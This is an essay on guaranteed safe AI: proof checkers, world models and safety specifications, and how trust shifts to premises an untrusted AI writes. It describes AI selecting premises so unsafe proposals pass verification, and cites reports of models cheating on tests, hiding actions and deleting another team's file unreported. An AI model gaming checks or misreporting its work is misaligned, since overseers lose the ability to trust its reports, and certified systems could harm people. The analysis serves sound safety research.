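# Trusting proofs about AI when an AI wrote the world model and the safety specification

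## World models, safety specifications and what a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Unlike a test, which tries the system on some inputs, a proof covers every input, and a computer can check it line by line. For most of its history the method took so much work that engineers used it only for small pieces of critical software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending it to advanced AI. Developers today mostly test for unsafe behaviour and patch what they find. Under the proposal, they would instead have to prove, before an AI system acts, that the effects of its actions stay within acceptable limits. The approach has since become mainstream in the field, at least as an aspiration, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes it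 among the research worth pursuing.

A proof about effects on the world needs a mathematical description of the world, and an AI may well write that description.

### The three parts of the framework

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that share three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* takes both and tries to produce a *proof certificate*, which is a proof, or a proved probability bound, that a small trusted program can check regardless of who or what produced it.

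One example is an AI that plans switching operations on an electrical grid. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a proponent, lists grids among the good uses for this approach because the science is solid and chaos does not dominate. Chatbots are a bad fit because nobody knows how to formally specify safety for something as open as natural language. In the grid example, the AI only proposes a plan. The world model predicts the load the plan would put on each line, and the specification forbids any load above a line's rating. The verifier then looks for a proof that the plan respects the ratings. The operators run the plan if the verifier finds a proof, and otherwise fall back on a more conventional option.

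Dalrymple and colleagues count a system as guaranteed safe when it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a verifier has produced relative to a world model and a safety specification. (They also allow a set of models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them.) A typical guarantee is an inequality:

P_M(the outcome violates S, given output a) ≤ ε

Here M is the world model, S the specification, a the AI's output and ε a small number, such as one in a million. The subscript matters most because it means the probability is the one M assigns. The inequality can therefore hold as proved while real-world violations happen at a different rate.

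The framework is more modest than the promise of zero failures that critics have sometimes taken it to be, and the proponent's essay distinguishes several strengths of proof. A boolean proof establishes that a statement is true, such as that two subsystems never run at the same time. A proof of a sound bound establishes, for example, that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates. A proof of convergence is weaker. It shows that a computation would reach a valid bound if it ran for long enough. Until then, the computation gives an estimate that deserves more trust the longer the computation runs, but that can be badly off if the computation has not yet encountered some rare but important class of outcomes.

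### Why a proof can come from a stranger

None of this requires trust in whoever finds the proof. A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a rule from a short, fixed list. Checking a proof takes patience but no insight, because one only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. Finding one is much harder, since every step must be chosen from an enormous number of legal moves, most of which lead nowhere. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C code, whose verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

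Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this asymmetry to build a security mechanism they called proof-carrying code. An operating system publishes a safety policy. Anyone who wants it to run a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the system checks the proof before running the program. The supplier can be careless or hostile, because the check rejects any invalid proof. The checker itself must be trusted, but it can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, a later work in the same tradition, describes a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code.

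An *untrusted AI*, meaning one whose work may be wrong by mistake or by design, can fill the supplier's role. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) argues for this division of labour. De Moura is the original designer of Lean, a programming language in which people write proofs that a computer checks. A few thousand lines of code check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. Kleppmann points out that if a language model hallucinates halfway through a proof, the checker rejects the attempt and the model has to try again.

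The arrangement already works for proofs too long for any human to referee. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at it, as he recounts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the result until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine, which showed that the theorem follows without anyone having to read all 13 million lines.

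In Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends a strict procedure for checking them. A trusted party writes a "challenge" file that contains the theorem's statement but no proof, and the untrusted party submits a solution. A tool called comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and confirms that its statement matches the challenge exactly, including every definition the statement depends on. The tool also rejects any axiom not on the permitted list, and in its strictest mode it runs the proof through several independently written checkers. Checkers do have bugs, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates one that has since been patched. Engineers can fix such bugs, but even a perfect checker would not test the assumptions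 in the challenge file.

### Models that are vague on purpose

An obvious objection to guarantees relative to a model is that every model of the world is wrong somewhere. Proponents answer that a model can be inexact without being false.

Suppose an AI plans to run a pump for another minute, and the pump's seal fails at 60 degrees. Nobody knows the exact temperature, but the world model states that it is now below 50 and that a minute of pumping adds at most 5 degrees. Together, these statements prove that the temperature will stay below 55, so the seal will hold. The proof covers every case the model allows, whether the temperature is now 31 degrees or 49.5, and whether the minute adds one degree or four.

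A model like this is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. Let R be the set of behaviours the real pump can show, M the set the model allows, and S the set the specification accepts. If R lies inside M, and M lies inside S, then R lies inside S. The verifier proves that M lies inside S, but we assume that R lies inside M. A worn bearing that heats the pump by 12 degrees a minute would make that assumption false.

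The model of the pump is also *nondeterministic*. It lists what may happen without saying how likely each possibility is. This is different from spreading probability evenly between 0 and 50 degrees, which would be a definite claim (that the temperature exceeds 45 one time in ten, for instance) and quite possibly a false one. Models can combine nondeterminism with probability. Say that engineers can place a cooling fan's chance of failing in a given hour only somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. The model then contains a whole set of probability distributions, one for each value in that range, and the verifier has to prove its bound for the worst of them. The guarantee becomes

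max over P in the set of P(the outcome violates S, given output a) ≤ ε

and it holds whichever distribution in the set is the right one. The technical name for this is imprecise probability.

A verifier this cautious will refuse good actions along with bad ones, because it must allow for everything in the model. The proponent's essay gives the example of guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people. One might check each of the virus's proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it into a cell. This test doesn't require simulating a whole human body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

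People disagree about how far this can go. In the online discussion of the 2024 paper, one sceptic argued that conservatism helps little. A model that cannot distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security hole will either let the exploit through or forbid all code, and distinguishing them may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI itself has. A defender of the framework answered that a world model only has to predict the variables in the specification, just as engineers prove that a bridge can withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers prove protocols secure without modelling their users. The sceptic replied that the variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything else, and that we already have the tools for bridges and protocols.

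Both seem right about their own examples. Proving that an AI never tampers with a particular sensor may need only a modest world model, while proving that it never causes serious harm needs an enormous one. People will be most tempted to have an AI write the enormous models.

### Who writes the model, and who reads it

The 2024 paper ranks ways of obtaining a world model on a scale from 0 to 5, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Several levels involve probabilistic causal models, which describe what quantities influence others and with what probabilities.

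| Level | World model | The AI's part | Human audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the AI's design | No model to write | Nothing explicit to audit |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The trained network is the model | Not required, and hardly possible |
| 2 | A trained generator of probabilistic causal models | Writes the models | Partial: people test whether the generator gives enough credence to models that humans have made |
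| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models or programs | May help to write them | Required in full, by experts in the domain |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Left open | A proof does part of the auditor's work |
| 5 | None; the guarantee holds in every possible world | No model to write | No model to audit |

An AI can write the world model at levels 1, 2 and 3, but of these only level 3 includes a full human audit in its definition. Level 5 would remove the problem, but very few interesting facts about safety hold in every possible world. Level 4 is attractive but far off. *The Singapore Consensus* describes formally guaranteed world models, from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical law, as still challenging to construct.

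The scale for safety specifications runs from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, where the specification encodes everything that humans might want in all contexts. Level 7 is better read as a limit than as a plan, and proponents generally aim well below it. An important difference among the levels in between is whether the definition of safety sits inside a trained network or in a text that people can read and audit. The essay in defence of the framework proposes specifying which states a particular system must avoid, rather than human values in general. Under this proposal, AI assists by looking for gaps in a draft specification and producing examples of what the draft would wrongly permit.

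The same essay argues against fully automating the writing of world models, because that would expose them to the AI's mistakes and to sabotage. It proposes that narrow AI systems help human experts write the models, which people should ideally be able to audit in full. Monitoring the running system by comparing incoming data with the model's predictions would add another layer of defence. The framework depends heavily on people being able to keep up with the auditing, and whether they can is an empirical question.

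### What the certificate settles

The Lean manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean can check whether the proof is valid, but not whether the statement is the one anybody intended.

De Moura describes a harmless instance. Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original data at every compression level. The theorem covers only data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, about a gigabyte. Nobody had asked for this limit. Claude, working without guidance, chose a bound that was enough to complete the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. Anyone who reads the theorem can see the limit. The theorem gives no guarantee for larger files, and it gives none for the original C library because it is about the Lean version.

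Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to zero refutes the statement. The lines still compile, because a false statement can be meaningful. Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would soon discover this mistake. But if a statement is true and merely different from the one people wanted, proving it won't reveal the mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code alongside about 290 mathematical results. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and the proofs in the code can still be correct.

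In a safety proof, the world model M and the specification S are part of the statement being proved. They are *premises*, which the proof takes as given, along with any assumptions their authors attached. The certificate establishes that if the world behaves as M allows, then the AI's output violates S with probability at most ε. The checker verifies that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. In the pump example, it confirms that "below 50" and "adds at most 5" together give "below 55", but the certificate doesn't show whether anyone measured the temperature.

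This was acceptable in Necula and Lee's scheme because the operating system, the party at risk, defined the safety policy and required only a proof from the untrusted code producer. But an untrusted AI that writes the world model or the specification also supplies the proof's premises.

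## The objection that trust moves to the premises of the proof

People ask for a proof so that they don't have to take an AI's word that its proposal is safe. If the same AI wrote the premises, they are still taking its word about how the world works and what counts as safe.

The pump example used three sets of behaviours: R for the real system, M for the model and S for the specification. Add G, the behaviours that people would in fact find acceptable. The system is safe if R lies inside G, and the framework tries to get there through a chain in which each set lies inside the next:

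R ⊆ M ⊆ S ⊆ G

The verifier proves the middle link, M ⊆ S. The left link breaks if there is a *model gap*, meaning safety-relevant real behaviour that the world model rules out or makes too unlikely. The right link concerns the *specification gap*, the difference between what people meant and what the formal specification requires. A specification that is stricter than people meant only makes the system less useful, but a laxer one allows harmful outcomes. A valid proof of the middle link is no evidence for the outer two, so an AI that gets either of them wrong, even unintentionally, can get a dangerous proposal past a perfect checker.

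### How doubt about the premises limits the guarantee

Someone has to decide whether to act on the certificate. Let δ be the probability, in that person's judgement, that at least one premise is false, counting a specification as false if it accepts harmful outcomes. The probability of harm then splits in two:

P(harm) = P(harm | premises true) × (1 − δ) + P(harm | premises false) × δ

The certificate caps the first conditional probability at ε. It puts no cap at all on the second, which could be as high as 1. Hence

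P(harm) ≤ ε(1 − δ) + δ ≤ ε + δ

If ε = 0.000002 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.010002. Reducing ε to zero would lower the bound to 0.01, while halving δ, the doubt about the premises, would lower it to 0.005002, so the proof's precision makes almost no difference to the bound here. For the two terms to count equally, the decision-maker would have to be 99.9998% sure that every premise was true, and few claims about physical equipment justify that much confidence.

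Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* (2008) made the same split for scientific estimates of catastrophic risks, such as those from particle colliders. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If a catastrophe did happen, a flawed argument would be a much more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

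A δ of 1% may not be too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do. Biomedical papers differ from models of tanks, but their rate of serious flaws should be higher than their retraction rate, because a paper is retracted only if somebody notices the flaw.

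Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations. They think a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations is not unreasonable, and a long risk assessment contains many calculations. A sound proof checker almost eliminates the risk from calculation mistakes, but it leaves the theory and the model as doubtful as they were.

Safety engineers reached the same bound by another route. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who will say only that a system's probability of failure is below y, with confidence 1 − x. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this puts the remaining probability, x, on certain failure. The overall probability of failure is then x + y − xy, which is the formula above with x in place of δ and y in place of ε. In practice, assessors allow for such doubts by claiming less than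 the evidence suggests. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, doubts about how the software had been developed led assessors to weaken the reliability claim for the reactor's protection system by a factor of ten.

### Two valves on one tank

A tank has two shut-off valves on its feed line, and either one can stop the flow alone. The tank overflows only if both fail when the control system signals them to close. An AI proposes a filling schedule that relies on these valves, and it also writes the world model. The specification limits the probability that both fail on a given signal to 0.000002.

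In the AI's model, each valve fails on demand with probability 0.001, and the failures are independent. The probability that both fail is then 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, half the limit. The verifier produces a certificate, and the checker rightly accepts it.

Now suppose that 5% of each valve's failures have a cause that disables both valves, such as the loss of a shared compressed-air supply. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*: one event disables several components that the model treats as failing independently. The true figure has two parts:

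- both valves fail from the common cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- both valves fail separately: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

The sum is about 0.000051, some 25 times the limit. Each valve still fails once in a thousand demands, matching the model, so neither valve's separate record would reveal the problem.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the valves fail independently. The tank stays within the limit only if no more than about one valve failure in a thousand has a common cause. A cautious model that assumed nothing about how the failures were related would have to allow for both valves always failing together. The worst-case probability would then be 0.001, or 500 times the limit, and the verifier would find no proof.

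The example also shows that ε + δ can be far too pessimistic. An operator who assigns a 1% chance to the valves sharing a cause in this way, and a 99% chance to their being independent, should put the probability of overflow at about 0.0000015. That is still within the limit, because an overflow remains unlikely even when the premise is false. But the operator can do this calculation only if they know how the premise would fail, which here means having thought about the air supply. They would then want to include the air supply in the model.

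### Mistakes and chosen premises

So far we have treated false premises as accidents. Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside in a footnote, which is reasonable for their purposes. We can't set it aside for an untrusted AI, because one reason to distrust the AI is that it might choose premises for their effect rather than their truth.

Certification is much less reliable when an author picks premises to get its proposals through than when it makes honest mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them unsafe, and a correct model would expose every unsafe proposal and pass every safe one. If an honest author's model wrongly passes 5% of the unsafe proposals, 5 of them are certified along with the 900 safe ones, so about one certified proposal in 180 is unsafe. If the author instead picks whichever premises let each proposal pass, all 1,000 are certified and one in ten is unsafe,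 the same proportion as before any proofs.

An author that needs a mistake in the model to get a dangerous proposal accepted also makes false premises more likely to lead to harm. An honest mistake can fall anywhere in the model, often where it has little effect. This author will put the mistake in the part of the model that covers the danger, which pushes P(harm | premises false) towards 1, so the crude bound ε + δ no longer looks pessimistic.

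An AI can make this kind of selection without malice or even a plan, because redrafting until the verifier succeeds tends to keep the drafts whose errors are permissive. In the two-valve example, only a draft that assumes the valves fail independently passes, so the operators never see a draft that allows for common causes of failure.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a defence against an AI that hides harmful effects inside an otherwise correct solution. The verifier also demands a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or withhold it, which limits its influence to a single bit. The defence depends on someone other than the AI fixing the premises. An AI that writes the premises can choose among answers, because different premises make different answers the only correct one.

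Evidence from 2026 makes it hard to dismiss the worry about an AI that chooses its premises. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models given cyber tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described a British evaluation in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. In September, according to *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI gave its own examples of models that fabricated information and hid things from testers. The company said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

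*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures from the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan counted how often the model took a shortcut that fooled the scoring system or overstepped a boundary. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

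These percentages are not values of δ, because cheating on a cyber task is different from writing a false model of a tank. Researchers have measured defects in AI-written specifications more directly. The important similarity is that an AI gains by passing a mechanical test, and it can pass without doing what people wanted. Even 0.8% is 4,000 times the limit of two in a million in the two-valve example, and a test with 25 scenarios could not show that a model's rate was anywhere near that low.

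### An older dispute about programs

Computer scientists were arguing about the premises of proofs long before AI could write any. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, rework it and use it elsewhere, and that nobody would ever do this with thousands of lines of formal deduction. Small trusted checkers have answered this part of the argument by removing the need for people to read the whole proof, as with the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof. The paper also predicted that a verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a complex real-life program, but the verification of seL4 has since shown that prediction to be wrong.

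Two of the paper's other points have held up much better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step, which no proof covers. And a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. If the program fails and the programmers adjust the specification to fit it, the specification is no longer an independent check on the program. An AI that redrafts its premises until its proposal passes does the same thing faster.

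De Millo and colleagues also worried about how proofs affect engineers, who tend to remove redundancy once they feel a structure is provably right. When such a structure does fail, it fails badly. An operator who believed the two-valve certificate might decide the plant didn't need an overflow basin.

Leslie Lamport wrote in a rebuttal, *Letter to the Editor* (1979), that the paper contained excellent observations but wrong conclusions. He thought it offered a false choice between ignoring verification altogether and believing its most naive advocates.

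In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the whole enterprise confuses algorithms with programs. Algorithms are logical structures, which deduction can verify, whereas programs are causal models of those structures, which it cannot. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, replies that to verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", the proof takes a single step. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but it also shows how little a valid proof can establish, since every program satisfies that specification.

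Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that physics consists largely of theorems about simplified models, and that these were good enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would stop testing once they had a proof. Every simplifying assumption needs some attention, though not necessarily a formal proof. The developers of seL4, for instance, still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, and they test whether the kernel's programming interface is the one they intended. This seems the right standard, but it assumes that the people responsible know what their assumptions are and want to find the bad ones, and neither is certain when the author is an AI.

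### Critics and proponents of guaranteed safe AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, applied the objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' framework in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that proponents who offer a world model, a specification and a verifier have not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they must still convince everyone else that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't, but still recommends formal verification as one part of a portfolio.

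Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that Guaranteed Safe AI makes them explicit. An engineer who reads "the valve failures are independent" in a model can object to it, but nobody could if the assumption were implicit in the weights of a neural network that recommended filling schedules. The reply is weaker for things the model leaves out, since a model that omits the air supply contains no line about it for anyone to question. Moving trust to the premises helps if they are easier to check than the AI's proposals, and the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Joar Skalse disagree about whether they are.

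Andrew Dickson objects more broadly that mathematical proofs concern symbols and simplified representations, never the world itself. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail with perfect software.

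Dickson adds that there was good evidence that AI would help with proving theorems, but much less that it would help with modelling and specification, where many of the greatest difficulties lie. AI has since become extremely good at proving theorems, so the proof is now the easy part of a safety guarantee, and modelling and specification are the main obstacles.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be simplified and still be sound, like the model of the pump, and that operators who monitor the system can switch to a conservative backup when the model's predictions fail. Monitoring works well when trouble builds up gradually. It helps less with the two valves, because the first clear sign of a common cause may be that both valves fail at once, and by then the tank is overflowing.

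Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden defects or backdoors, and concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspection. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that people would also need to trust the hardware.

Steve Omohundro is more optimistic about what untrusted AI can contribute. He and the physicist Max Tegmark have proposed mathematically provable safeguards around dangerous technologies such as DNA synthesis machines. In an online discussion of the idea, Omohundro argued that a small trusted checker lets people use designs and software from any AI that supplies proofs with them. He expected to start from safety rules that people already follow, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's rules for biohazard laboratories,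 and to turn them into a form that computers can check. Another participant accepted the point about proofs but expected to need an AI to generate the right specifications.

Omohundro's argument works as long as the premises come from people. For example, an untrusted AI can safely design a valve controller if engineers wrote the requirement and the model of the valves. The argument doesn't cover cases where the AI also supplies the claim about how the valves fail. Ammann accepts this limit, and so opposes fully automating world modelling.

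### The change of direction in ARIA's programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. In early 2024 it set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Part of the money was for developing specialised AI systems that could use the programme's tools.

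By November 2025 general-purpose models had improved so quickly that this part no longer seemed worth funding. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said the agency would put its effort into a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance and auditing. Dalrymple also argued that an AI would find it much harder to cheat a trusted proof checker than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true if someone else has fixed the theorem, but an AI that can also edit the theorem can cheat more easily by changing what has to be proved.

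Ammann has since taken over as director, and the programme's revised thesis of May 2026 puts the premises near the centre of the work. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million once meant for machine learning has gone to the toolkit. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As AI systems produce more proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then understand and audit carefully. This is very close to the critics' objection, but Ammann treats it as a research problem. Part of the programme is research into ways to show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

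The thesis suggests that in fields such as climate science and epidemiology, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That is a much weaker goal, since a model with two independent valves is consistent even if it is incorrect. Ammann also lists an open question about the programme, which assumes that AI agents can substantially speed up formal work without anyone having to trust them blindly. How much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

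## Defects in AI-written specifications that a proof does not catch

Before a verifier can prove that something is safe, somebody has to state formally what people want. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives this task its name and argues that the main difficulty is checking the result, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. AI systems now do much of this work. Researchers have measured how well AI does it mostly on short programs, which they can run to see what errors a specification allows. They can't test a chemical plant as freely, so mistakes in its safety specification are likely to be harder to find.

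### Five kinds of defect

A specification for a program usually has two parts. The precondition P describes the inputs that the program must handle, and the postcondition Q describes what must hold for each output. A program C meets the specification if

for every input x, P(x) implies Q(x, C(x))

A safety specification can take the form "P implies Q", where P is the assumptions and Q is the acceptable outcomes. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so the program may do anything on an input that fails P. Tightening Q makes the specification harder to meet, but tightening P makes it easier, because the program then has to produce an acceptable outcome on fewer inputs.

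| Defect | In a specification for sorting a list | In a specification for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | The list has more than five items and fewer than three | The level starts above 2 metres and below 1 metre |
| Precondition that excludes the hard cases | No item occurs twice | Both valves close when signalled |
| Postcondition too weak | The output is in increasing order, so an empty output passes | The level stays below 20 metres, in a tank 3 metres deep |
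| Wrong property | The output is in decreasing order | The limit applies to the inflow instead of the level |
| Missing property | No clause requires tied items to keep their original order | No clause requires enough water to remain for the fire hoses |

If the assumptions contradict each other, P(x) is false for every x, so every program meets the specification, including one that deletes the list. A proof that such a program meets the specification is a *vacuous proof*: it is valid but establishes nothing useful. In the other rows, the proof establishes something, but not what people wanted.

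A weak postcondition is hard to distinguish from a missing property, since an empty output passes the sorting specification only because no clause requires it to contain the original items. The practical difference is whether the written request states or implies the requirement. "Sort this list" plainly implies that the output should keep the items, so a careful reader can spot the gap. But perhaps nobody mentioned ties or fire hoses, in which case the reader has no written requirement to check the specification against.

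Benchmarks generally also count specifications that are too strict and reject correct outputs, so their failure rates are not rates of dangerous specifications.

### How often AI makes these mistakes

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing formal specifications for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The agents wrote for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on all of the site's official test cases and "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models passed on between 21.5% and 25.5%, and they often failed because their specifications did not compile.

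Some of these specifications failed only because they were too lax. GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications accepted every valid input and every correct output on 76.6% of the problems, but passed everything on only 57.8%. On the other 18.8%, they also accepted something they should have rejected. The same subtraction gives 7.6% for Opus 4.6 and 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lack of programming ability doesn't explain the failures. The researchers had Python code from GPT-5.3 Codex for 187 of the problems it specified wrongly, and the code was correct for 153 of them.

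All of these models have stronger successors. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested one, GPT-6.1 Sol, inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On a set of 120 Java methods, 88% of its specifications passed the verifier, but only 60% were also adequate, meaning that they held on at least three quarters of the correct executions and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong outputs. On a second set of 120 methods, 74% passed and 25% were also adequate. The adequacy measure is rough, as it matched the judgement of two human raters on only 67 of 100 specifications, but the gap between the passing and adequate shares is large.

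Misu and colleagues also examined 14,936 specifications that had passed the verifier, nearly all of them from older models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition at all. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the program, so the verifier had checked a different program from the one the user supplied. About a third of the accepted specifications lacked a postcondition under two families of prompts, compared with 2.6% under another.

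*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a standard set of programming problems. Only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition. These figures do not show that 98% of the proofs were vacuous, because the check only looks for names and so rejects a meaningful postcondition that writes out its condition in place. The worked example in the prompt also had no postcondition, so the model may have copied its format.

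In a second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues tested their own pipeline, built at the company Emergence AI, which rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) still failed hidden tests. These failures could come from specifications too weak to exclude the wrong program, though some could come from errors in translating the programs into Rust or in the tests themselves. The totals don't show how many failures each cause produced.

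Outright vacuity seems to be rare when the prompt demands a full contract (a precondition and a postcondition together). *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, most of them now old, on 762 tasks and examined 7,081 contracts that Verus had accepted. Only 104 had a precondition that admitted no input or a postcondition that excluded no output. Yet only 42.3% of the contracts passed three further checks, which looked for vacuity, ran test cases and compared each contract with a reference. The true share of good contracts may be higher, because for 55% of those that failed a check, the only evidence was that Verus couldn't prove a match with the reference, which can happen because the prover gives up. Verus proved that 69.4% of all the contracts guaranteed at least as much as the reference, the comparison that matters most for safety.

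The reference contracts have defects too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious ones, and reviewers found a probable defect in 36, most often a missing guarantee. One reference contract, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the answer to be in the array. All 11 accepted AI-written contracts did require it, so they at first failed the comparison with the reference.

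*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications for testing AI programmers. According to *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's team checked the specifications manually and judged roughly one in ten to be too weak and another one in six to be a poor translation of the original task.

### Vacuity checks and witnesses

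Engineers have checked automatically for vacuous proofs since Ilan Beer and colleagues' 1997 work on hardware. Suppose a chip designer proves that an acknowledgement eventually follows every request. If the chip never issues a request, the statement is true but useless. To detect this, the designer replaces "an acknowledgement follows" with something impossible and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it did not depend on the acknowledgement.

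Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to contracts. They use Verus to try to prove that no input satisfies the precondition and, separately, that every output satisfies the postcondition. If either proof succeeds, the contract is vacuous. A failed attempt is inconclusive because the prover may have run out of time.

A *witness*, a concrete example that anyone can check independently, proves that a specification's assumptions don't contradict each other. A solver searches for an input that satisfies all the assumptions at once, and substituting that input into each assumption confirms the result.

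Contradictions can accumulate in a specification without any intent to deceive. Houdini, a conventional non-AI tool, starts with many template clauses and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so incompatible preconditions accumulate. Misu and colleagues found that in 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. Houdini also had the highest acceptance rate in their study, at 94.2% on one of the two benchmarks. An AI that keeps redrafting a specification until the verifier accepts it is also selecting for acceptance, which contradictory preconditions make easier to get.

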